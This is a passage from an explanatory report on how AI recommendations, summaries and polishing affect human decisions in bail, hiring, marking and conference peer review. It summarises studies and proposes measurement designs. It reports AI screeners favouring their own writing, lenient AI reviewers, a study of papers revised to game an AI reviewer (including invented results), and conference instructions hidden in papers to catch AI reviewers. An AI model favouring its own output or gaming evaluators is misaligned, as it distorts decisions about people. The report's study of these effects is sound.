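| Judge's decision matched the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool advised against it | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool advised it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge demanded cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation about three times out of four when the judge saw it, but they matched 70% of the time even when the judge didn't, so the second column alone overstates the tool's influence. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it probably changed about one decision in twenty, or more. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendations made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions,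 concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The effects on some individual defendants might be larger than the averages suggest.

An employer could copy this design without letting the AI decide anything. The AI would generate a recommendation for every candidate, and the employer would show it to the panel in a random half of cases, then compare how often the panel's decision matched the recommendation in each half.

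### Who uses AI, and which drafts survive

Another weakness of records of voluntary use is that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Abdulhai and colleagues found that ICLR 2026 reviews written entirely by AI gave papers an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human-written reviews. The AI may have been more generous, but reviewers who hand the job to an AI may also be less careful or more lenient, or may have received different papers.

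An apparent effect can shrink when similar cases are compared. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined whether reviewers who used AI were especially lenient toward papers written with AI. Across all papers, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38. Among reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to about 0.10, which could be due to chance. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

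Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. If lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI, the AI will still seem to make reviews more lenient. An employer has the same problem if its most generous managers are the first to adopt the assistant. The employer can compare each manager's decisions before and after she started using the assistant, but she may have started because her workload had grown, which could also have changed her decisions.

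Missing drafts can make even a careful analysis impossible. The website that hosts these conference reviews overwrites ratings when reviewers change them, so Sharma and colleagues could see only the final ones. Similarly, a manager who types rough notes into a chatbot and pastes the result into the hiring system leaves no record of what she first thought.

Unrecorded AI use also contaminates the comparison group. In the ICML survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. If some of the "human" notes in an employer's files are AI-edited, the difference between the two groups will usually look smaller than it is. Detectors can't reliably identify these notes afterwards, which is why Saha and colleagues consider rules that allow only polishing unenforceable at present. The practical solution is to have the hiring system save the manager's first version, with the time and her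 provisional verdict, before she can open the assistant.

### Comparing the measures

Managers and software companies may try to improve their score on a measure once it affects them, so it helps to know in advance how they could do it.

| Measure | What it needs | What it shows | How people can game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift | Decisions on comparable cases with and without AI text | Whether the AI makes decisions harsher or milder overall | Offset harsh edits with lenient ones |
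| Excess disagreement | The same files decided from raw and edited notes, plus a repeat raw panel | A minimum for the flip rate, which can miss close cases | Pick easy files, or use careless people for the repeat panel to raise the baseline |
| Weight of advice | A first number, the AI's number and a final number | How far people move toward the AI | Look at the AI's number before entering the "first" one, or choose a flattering formula |
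| Douer and Meyer's human share | Many AI outputs and outcomes from a stable process | How poorly the AI's output predicts the outcome | Override the AI at random |
| Text kept unchanged | Saved AI drafts and final versions, plus a no-AI baseline for revisions | How much the writer altered | Make trivial changes |
| Override rate | The AI's proposals and final decisions, plus how often people working alone would agree with the AI | With that baseline, how much the AI raised agreement | Override proposals in cases that don't matter |
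| Review time | Time logs and the length of each file | Which reviews were too quick to be real | Leave the file open |
| Blind re-decision | Original evidence, and two new people per file | How often decisions made with AI differ from fresh ones, beyond ordinary noise | Leave awkward files out of the sample |
| Rollouts, outages and updates | Exact dates, and similar cases that the change didn't affect | Usually the average shift; for updates, dependence on the model | Choose favorable offices or dates after seeing the results |

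## Hiring: AI in applications, interview notes and recommendations

Researchers have measured outcomes at several stages of hiring, but mostly before anyone writes interview notes. For the team-leader job in the interview-notes case, AI may have written or rewritten almost everything in the file by the time the panel meets. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes employers drafting job listings with AI, applicants writing résumés with chatbots, and another AI screening the applications and passing recommendations to managers. To find where AI could have changed the result, the employer has to check at each stage who could still compare the AI's text with the original.

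| Stage | What AI may write | Who can see the original | Evidence about outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job advertisement | The advertisement, from a manager's list of needs | The manager | A study of an online labor platform |
| Application | Corrections, or a whole cover letter | The applicant | A large field experiment, and records from an online labor platform |
| Screening | A score, ranking or summary | The employer, if anyone opens the résumé | Mostly simulations in which models play the employer |
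| Recommendation | "Interview" or "reject" | The recruiter, if the résumé is alongside | An experiment with paid online participants |
| Interview | A report on the interview, or polished notes | The interviewer, and others only if someone saved the recording or rough notes | Field experiments on AI-led interviews, but apparently none on polished notes |
| References and performance reviews | The letter or review | The person who signs it | Apparently only studies of the wording |

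An edit to the job advertisement can change who applies. If a manager asks for "someone who can calm people down" and the AI writes "proven leadership experience", some good candidates will not apply. There is little evidence on how often this matters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites earlier research in which AI help with writing job posts increased the number of posts but not the number of matches between employers and workers.

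### Applications

The best evidence that writing help can change who gets hired comes from an experiment that predates ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports on 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, had a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as their résumé on the site, and suggested corrections. It didn't write text from scratch. The main analysis covers the roughly 195,000 people who wrote something in their profile and were approved by the site.

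About 3.3% of those with the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.1% of those without it. That is an 8% increase, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Among those who found hourly work, people with the tool earned 8.4% more on average, $18.62 an hour compared with $17.17, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The wage comparison includes only people who were hired, so the tool may have changed which people got work rather than what any one person earned.

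Employers saw only the corrected résumés. Whether the tool misled them depends on why they care about good writing. Van Inwegen and colleagues distinguish a "clarity view", in which a well-written résumé makes it easier to see what the applicant can do, from a "signaling view", in which good writing is itself evidence of ability and a tool that supplies it hides information the employer wanted. If the signaling view were right, employers should have been disappointed with the hired workers who had the tool. But they rated workers from the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 out of 10 with the tool and 8.835 without it.

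These ratings are a fairly weak test. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, only about one in 14 of the hired workers who had it got the job because of it. Those workers could have been noticeably worse than the rest without lowering the average rating much. The researchers calculated that these workers were unlikely to be a full standard deviation worse (2.3 points on the ten-point scale), but a smaller difference could easily have gone undetected.

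Tools that write the whole application seem to have a different effect. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before LLMs were widely used, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers put much less value on tailored proposals, which no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

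Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from the written proposal. They estimated that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often than in the market before LLMs, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is partly because able workers tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers have little to compare except price.

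Employers' actual response was less dramatic. Cui and colleagues examined the same site before and after it introduced a one-click cover-letter writer in April 2023. The link between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant weakened by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, which may favor established workers over newcomers. The researchers found no change in the total number of interviews or hires. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the site added its tool, so the tool may not explain the whole decline.

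The link also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, and they apparently began to discount all of them. So AI text can affect an applicant who never used AI. In the earlier notation, it can change the reader's rule *D* as well as the text *t*.

The two sets of results are compatible. The 2021 tool removed mistakes from text that people had written themselves, and employers had no particular reason to distrust a clean résumé. The later tool produced what employers had been using to tell applicants apart.

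### Screening

When an AI also reads the applications, its preferences about writing can affect who gets through. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, then compared it with the person's and chose which was stronger.

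Most models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human-written ones. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models had a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human's, so a bias of 82% means that it chose its own about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Three of the models tended to choose their own summaries even where human judges thought the person's was better.

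In a separate check, Xu and colleagues told the models to improve the clarity and wording of the existing summary while preserving the candidate's experience and qualifications. Most models still preferred the version they had revised, though the bias was generally smaller. This is one of the few hiring results about edits that only polish the text, but a model, not a person, judged the summaries.

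To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one with a summary by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten. Averaged across three models, résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Style should matter less in real hiring, because applicants differ in experience and skills, while these pools contained two versions of each person.

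A newer audit suggests that AI evaluators favor certain models' writing less when they can also see the candidate's résumé. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine models score them. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favored model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the résumé, the largest average gain was 0.12. However, one of the nine evaluators, DeepSeek V3.2, became considerably more biased when it had the résumé, so showing a model the original evidence doesn't always reduce the bias.

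The audit also estimated how many candidates would lose a place. Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates by résumé alone, then added the letters and counted how many of the top 25 dropped out. When every letter came from the same model, about 8% dropped out. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 7.3% dropped out, or 1.8 of the 25. This distortion is worth fixing, but it is about as large as the noise in the scoring.

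Employers can reduce a model's bias toward its own writing. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o brought its bias down to 30%. But a less biased screener isn't necessarily better at picking candidates, so employers should test that too.

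**Summaries of résumés.** Many tools summarize an application for a recruiter, who may never open the résumé. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a different race or gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. They also ran the same résumé twice under the same name to measure how much the text varied by chance.

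The facts in the AI's summaries stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed. The assessments varied slightly more, and the larger differences were concentrated in a small share of cases. When another AI made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made individual decisions less stable but didn't consistently hurt any one group. Nobody has shown that human recruiters would react in the same way. An earlier study, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found some differences between summaries when it varied the candidate's race and almost none when it varied gender.

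A cautious employer could ask the tool for the factual sentences only, and leave the assessment to the recruiter.

### Recommendations

Some tools go further and recommend whom to interview. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people in the United States each had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these recommendations to favor one group, the other or neither.

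Without AI recommendations, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, people picked both favored candidates about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When the bias was milder, their choices followed the AI's at roughly the same rate. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were influenced by them in some conditions.

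This experiment tested recommendations, not edits. Recommending a candidate influences the choice much more strongly than changing the wording of an application, so the 90% figure doesn't measure the effect of polishing. Even for recommendations, the figure is probably higher than it would be in real hiring. The candidates were deliberately similar, so the AI's advice gave people an easy way to break a tie, and the participants were paid volunteers who didn't have to work with anyone they chose. Recruiters who know the job and have a clearly better candidate may follow the AI's advice less often.

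In real hiring, there is more evidence about what AI tools recommend than about how employers use those recommendations. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers. One company's software labeled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". About 26% of Black applicants had applied for a position where the tool recommended Black candidates less than four-fifths as often as the most favored group. The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions, because the tool favored a group for some jobs and disfavored it for others. An employer should therefore check each type of job separately. To learn how much the labels affect its recruiters' decisions, it could adapt the Dane County bail experiment.

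### Interviews, references and reviews

Hiring teams increasingly read an AI's account of an interview instead of the interview itself. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how this affects outcomes. The researchers invited applicants for four technical jobs to an AI-conducted interview, and 1,108 completed it. The AI then wrote a report that rated each person's skills and gave an overall score. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate either to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a score based on it, or to one who also saw the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them.

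Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Recruiters with the report also picked people with lower résumé scores, so the AI's text evidently changed who was shortlisted, probably for the better. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system, but the random assignment and blind final interview make it less likely that this affected the result.

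But the recruiters without the report had no information from the interview, so the experiment shows that an AI's report is better than nothing, but not whether it is as good as the transcript. The report linked to the full transcript and video, but recruiters typically didn't use them, so most wouldn't have known if the AI had left out a candidate's best answer. An expert who watched 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of judgments about whether the candidate had shown any ability in a given skill. That supports those ratings, but the check didn't cover finer differences between candidates.

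*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 67,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, but the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an AI rewrites a human interviewer's notes.

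There seems to be no published trial of that, even though AI editing is common at work. Researchers who had summaries available have tended to study something else. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a model summarized the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs and scored them, but the main analysis used only its overall hiring score.

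Some indirect evidence suggests that the wording of interview material matters. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models playing the employer penalized candidates who gave hedged rather than confident answers. A tool that tidied a transcript by deleting "I think" could therefore help a candidate if another AI scored it. Deleting the interviewer's "I'm not sure he's ready" can have the opposite effect. But these evaluators were AIs, and a human panel may react differently.

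The evidence on references is also indirect. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found gender biases in reference letters written by the LLMs of the time. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (2024) cites research in which letters with more "communal" language, such as words about social life and personal concerns, tended to go with worse hiring decisions. Together, the two papers suggest that an AI-written letter could hurt a woman's chances, but neither tested whether it did. The LLMs in the 2023 paper wrote the letters from scratch, so a manager who only uses AI to polish her own letter might introduce less bias. There also seems to be no evidence on how using AI to write performance reviews affects who gets an internal vacancy, though reviews often decide this.

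### When polishing makes hiring fairer

Polishing interview notes may also help the panel. Suppose two managers interview the same candidate and reach the same view, but one writes clearly and the other doesn't. If the panel is more impressed by the clear notes, the candidate's chances depend on whose notes the panel reads. An AI that removes this difference in writing makes the process fairer, even though it changes some outcomes.

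This argument is stronger for interview notes than for cover letters. A well-written cover letter may be evidence of the applicant's effort or ability, and employers on Freelancer.com used it that way. The manager's spelling is not evidence about the candidate, so the panel loses nothing when an AI corrects it. But the same edit can also remove information the panel needs, such as how confident the manager was.

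An employer can separate the two effects if it knows what each manager thought before the AI changed anything. It could record a few hundred interviews, have two managers watch each one and write notes, and ask each manager for a private rating of the candidate from 0 to 100. It would also need a measure of how well each manager writes, such as blind ratings of an unrelated report. Separate panels would then score the candidates from raw, AI-polished or human-polished notes. Additional panels would score the raw notes again to measure how much scores vary by chance.

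For two candidates, whom both managers privately rated 70 and 50, the panels' average scores might look like this:

| Notes | Candidate A, clear writer | Candidate A, poor writer | Candidate B, clear writer | Candidate B, poor writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 70 | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Helpful polishing | 70 | 68 | 50 | 48 |
| Distorting polishing | 62 | 61 | 57 | 56 |

With the raw notes, a candidate loses 12 points if their manager writes badly. Both kinds of polishing nearly remove that penalty. But helpful polishing keeps the 20-point gap between the candidates, while distorting polishing shrinks it to 5 because it makes everyone sound much the same. An employer that checked only whether managers' writing skill still mattered would think both had worked.

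More generally, the employer can fit the panel's score *S* to

*S* = *a* + *bR* + *cW*,

where *R* is the manager's private rating and *W* is her writing skill. Helpful polishing brings *c* close to zero and leaves *b* at least as large as before. If *b* falls, the panel is learning less about what the manager thought. If *a* changes, the AI may be making everyone look better or worse, which neither gap in the table would reveal. The employer should also check for individual flips, which these averages can hide.

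The private ratings show whether the panel understood the manager, but she may have misjudged the candidate. To find out whether polishing leads to better hires, the employer could have someone who hasn't seen the notes give a final interview to every candidate any panel chose, and compare how many from each group pass.

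## Grading and peer review: AI in marks, comments and referee reports

Teachers and scientific reviewers usually give a number along with their comments, which makes the effect of AI easier to measure than in hiring. Several people often judge the same piece of work, so researchers can compare judgments made with and without AI. The evidence is much better for peer review than for marking, because conferences have run large randomized trials. Research on marking has mostly compared an AI's marks with a teacher's, rather than testing what teachers do after they see the AI's mark.

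### When a teacher sees the AI's mark

An AI's suggested mark can do more damage the further it is from the mark the teacher would have given. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave a set of physics essays 66.3 on average. AI models gave the same essays 52.4, or 53.6 when they had the marking scheme. If a teacher who would have given 66 sees a suggestion of 52 and moves a fifth of the way toward it (a weight of advice of 0.2), her student loses almost 3 marks.

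Other AI markers are too generous. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a study of psychology essays in which the AI graded more leniently than the instructors and its grades didn't agree with theirs. A school therefore has to test its tool on its own assignments.

An AI can match the average human mark without being a good marker. When the physics models also saw five essays with their human marks, their average mark rose to 64.0, close to the human average. But the human markers agreed poorly with one another about individual essays, so an AI could match their average just by learning which marks are typical. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a similar problem when they had AI models score 984 papers on a five-point scale. With the prompt that best tracked human scores, GPT-5.4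 was off by 0.69 points on average, compared with 0.68 if every paper had simply been given 2.5.

The order of events may matter as well. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), 10 trainee teachers and 5 experienced ones marked 50 essays by themselves, then saw an AI's scores, explanations and confidence levels and could change their marks. This order preserves an unaided mark for every essay, so a school that copies it can calculate the weight of advice. To learn whether the order matters, it would also need teachers who see the AI's mark first, and others who mark twice without AI. Suppose independent examiners agree that an essay deserves 60, and the AI suggests 70. The average marks might be:

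| Group | First mark | Final mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks twice without AI | 61 | 61 |
| Marks alone, then sees the AI's mark | 61 | 64 |
| Sees the AI's mark before marking | | 67 |

Here the AI makes teachers less accurate whether they see its mark before or after choosing their own, but it shifts their marks twice as far when they see it first. The school should include essays that the AI marks correctly, because a teacher who ignores good advice also makes mistakes.

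Teachers who mark work before consulting an AI might stick to their mark even after the AI points out a real error. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) looked for this tendency in a randomized trial. Some reviewers scored a paper that was made to look worse than it was, and later revised their scores. Others saw it at its best from the start. The two groups' final scores were almost the same, so the researchers found no evidence that reviewers had stuck to their first score. However, the evidence that the worse version had lowered overall scores was fairly weak, so reviewers may have had little to correct. The trial also didn't test whether people stick to a score that an AI suggests.

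Schools can also hide the AI's mark from the teacher and use it as a check. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes sending a question to another human marker when the first marker and the AI disagree widely. This can still shift results if the AI is biased in one direction. An AI that marks 14 points too low would mostly flag generous marks, so the second markers would correct many generous mistakes and few harsh ones. The school could avoid this by subtracting the AI's usual bias before comparing marks and by sending some unflagged scripts to a second marker.

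### AI as the sole marker

In England, AI can't be the only marker of work that counts toward a regulated qualification. Ofqual, the exams regulator, told awarding organizations this in September 2023, according to Tes' *Exams*. Ofqual (2026) restated the rule in a January working paper on AI in marking. The rule is based on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* applies the rule both to work that schools and colleges mark themselves and to work the awarding body marks.

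The ban on *sole* marking doesn't settle how much the human has to do. A teacher who accepts the AI's mark on every script is still formally a person who undertakes marking. She would be the decision maker under the signature test but not under the review test.

Appeals are a practical reason to ask for more than a person's sign-off on an AI's mark. In Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, tells MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also warns that the current system, which lets students request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if an AI had been the primary marker.

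A school might try to meet this demand with another tool that *Beyond human subjectivity and error* describes. The teacher enters a mark, such as 5 out of 10, and the AI drafts an explanation for her to use, change or discard. The mark is entirely hers, but the explanation may contain reasons she never had. A student who appeals would then argue against the AI's reading of the essay. The teacher could prevent this by noting her main reasons before the AI writes anything.

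### How two marks change who passes

Small shifts in marks matter because many students are close to the pass line. Suppose 3% of all students get each mark near the line. If AI help leads teachers to raise every mark by 2, the students who were 1 or 2 marks short now pass, and the pass rate rises by about 6 percentage points. For small shifts, the change in the pass rate is about the share of students at each mark times the size of the shift. The teacher who moved a fifth of the way toward the harsh physics AI took off 2.8 marks. If every teacher did that, about 8% of all students would fail instead of passing.

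If AI help instead adds 2 marks to half of the scripts and takes 2 from the other half, the pass rate stays the same, but the flip rate is still 6%, because 3% of students gain a pass and 3% lose one.

This calculation assumes a fixed pass mark. Ofqual (2026) explains in its May newsletter that English exam boards set grade boundaries once marking is nearly complete. They set higher boundaries for easier papers. If every script gained 2 marks, a board could raise the boundary by 2 and the same students would pass.

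The board can't fix the problem by raising the pass boundary if only some markers use AI. Suppose AI adds 2 marks to half of the scripts, and the board raises the boundary by 1 to keep the overall pass rate steady. Students whose markers used AI are 1 mark better off, and the others are 1 mark worse off. About 3% of the first group then pass only because of who marked their script, and about 3% of the second group fail for the same reason.

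### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

Scientific conferences also have a cutoff. At the large machine learning conferences, three or four reviewers usually score and comment on each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends whether to accept it. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so outsiders can study how reviews relate to decisions.

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the detector's error rate on pre-ChatGPT reviews, they estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. Nearly half of the papers had at least one review that the detector flagged. Among reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted ones gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

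To see whether decisions also differed, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The gap was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6.

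These figures don't isolate the effect of polishing. Some reviewers may have used AI to fix their grammar and others to write the whole review, and Russo Latona and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart. AI use also wasn't randomly assigned, so lenient reviewers may have used it more. And conference places are limited, so part of the gap may come from papers that lost a place to a competitor with an AI-assisted review.

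### Feedback that left the writing to the reviewer

The randomized ICLR 2025 feedback trial avoided the selection problem. The AI read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It commented on vague criticisms, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, without suggesting new criticisms or rewriting anything. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of models. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for one version, and the reviewer changed the question to one about a newer version.

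About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, but their scores barely changed. During the review period, 8.1% of those who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference in the average score change. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. This gap could be due to chance, and the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 3 percentage points.

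So AI can change a good deal of text without clearly changing the verdicts. This may be because the reviewers had already chosen their scores and had to write every revision themselves. A teacher could use AI in the same way, by asking it which of her comments are unclear and then rewriting those herself.

### What the ICML 2026 experiment can show

ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted this policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to a complete ban on AI. Acceptance rates were almost identical, as were average scores, at 3.32 out of 6 under the permissive policy and 3.31 under the ban. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Area chairs rated them slightly better, but adjusting for length removed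 about half of the difference in ratings.

Many reviewers broke the rules. Some used AI despite the ban, and in a later survey 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. About 16% had the AI draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. One reviewer admitted they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". The conference hid instructions in the papers that made an AI insert telltale phrases into its output, but this caught only a small share of violations.

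Even so, the policy changed behavior enough to provide a rough check on the ICLR 2024 result. A detector labeled as human-written 59% of sampled reviews for papers moved to the ban and 37% of those for papers left under the permissive policy. With nearly four reviews per paper, that is about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews per paper under the permissive policy. If each extra AI-assisted review raised a paper's chances by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate under that policy should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so an increase of more than 1.7 points is unlikely.

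The detector's percentages come from a few hundred reviews, so the expected increase could easily be a point too high. But the result suggests that AI-assisted reviews caused less of the ICLR 2024 gap than the matched comparison implies. The findings could also both be right if the ICML policy mainly changed how many reviewers polished their text, while the reviews that raised scores at ICLR were ones AI wrote from scratch.

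### How much leniency the human removes

Sharma and colleagues compared reviews by people who used AI with reviews that an AI wrote alone. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher. When human reviewers used AI, the corresponding gaps were only 0.24 and 0.34 points.

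Human involvement appears to remove most of the AI's leniency, but the reviewers may not have been correcting the AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers might have lowered the AI's rating, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to expand on their own criticisms. In the last case, the AI never chose the score, so there was no leniency to remove.

GPT-4o also gave almost every paper a score between 6 and 7, whatever its quality, which makes its scores nearly useless for choosing between papers. Reviewers who used AI still told good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than those who didn't. The AI users were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous to papers that another reviewer had scored 3 or lower, but hardly more generous to better ones. Most weak papers would be rejected anyway, so this leniency can raise average scores without changing many decisions.

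Area chairs have more power than any one reviewer, and many of them use AI too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI use in up to 49% of the area chairs' written recommendations at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted recommendation had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. For a paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a chance of about 55%.

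The chairs don't seem to have copied the AI's verdicts. When GPT-4o made its own recommendations on 230 papers from the same conference, it recommended accepting only 19%, while the chairs had accepted 47%. Perhaps the more generous chairs were also more likely to use AI, or chairs were more likely to use it after deciding to accept a paper. Only a trial could show whether the AI changed any of these decisions. In 2026, ICML gave its reviewers detailed rules on AI but its area chairs no specific guidance, and 47% of the chairs who answered the survey had used AI.

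### When the reasons change more than the score

At ICLR 2026, AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, about 7% higher than the 4.13 average for human-written reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this gap as 10% in one place and a full point in another. The gap is far smaller than GPT-4o's leniency in the ICLR 2025 simulation, even though AI apparently wrote nearly all of the text in the AI-generated reviews. Many of these reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and left only the writing to the AI. Newer models may also be harsher than GPT-4o.

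The reasons in the reviews differed much more than the scores. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one AI-generated review, so differences between the papers can't explain the results. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to mention clarity as a weakness. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale.

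These differences matter even when the score is the same, because authors use reviews to decide what to fix. If a review asks for more experiments when the main problem is a confusing explanation, the authors might add the experiments and leave the explanation unchanged. A school student could get the right mark and still spend a term working on the wrong weakness.

### Polishing the comments and polishing the work

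Authors and students also use AI to polish the work being judged, which raises a different problem from AI that helps the judge. A teacher may give a polished essay a higher mark, but she is still judging what is in front of her. The essay may be poor evidence of what the student can do, and the school can respond with rules for students or a supervised exam. If AI rewrites the teacher's comments, a second marker may get a false account of what the teacher thought of the essay.

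The clearest results on the effect of polishing come from AI reviewers. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with AI reviewers and had another AI rewrite human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. Papers that had averaged 5.69 out of 10 averaged 5.94 after the AI polished 40% of the text. The acceptance threshold was 6, so the average paper would still have been rejected, but one that started just below the threshold could have been accepted.

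Human reviewers may not reward the same style. Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers preferred papers written entirely by AI to human-written papers on the same topics. They then showed 13 people with computer science training the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favored the AI's paper. Without knowing who wrote which paper, these judges chose the human-written one 57% of the time and the AI's 33%, and called the rest ties. The study compared whole papers, so it doesn't show how people react to polishing alone.

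Authors can also edit a paper to please an AI reviewer. Hatzel and colleagues had one model review each of 984 papers and revise it in response, up to ten times, and reported higher overall scores for 36% of them. Their settings ranged from cosmetic edits to one that allowed invented results, so the 36% figure doesn't measure the effect of polishing alone. Using the same model as reviewer and editor also probably made the reviewer's preferences easier to satisfy.

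An AI's taste in writing can affect a human decision if the person relies on its suggested score. A school can test its AI's taste by having it mark original and polished copies of the same essays, with the content unchanged and a marking scheme that gives no credit for style. Suppose the AI gives the polished copies 2 more marks, and teachers move halfway toward its suggestions. Students who polish their essays would then gain 1 mark, even if their teachers didn't care about style. If 3% of students are at each mark near the pass line, about 3% of those who polish would pass because of it.

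## Legal drafting and official decisions: AI in memos, reports, case summaries and rulings

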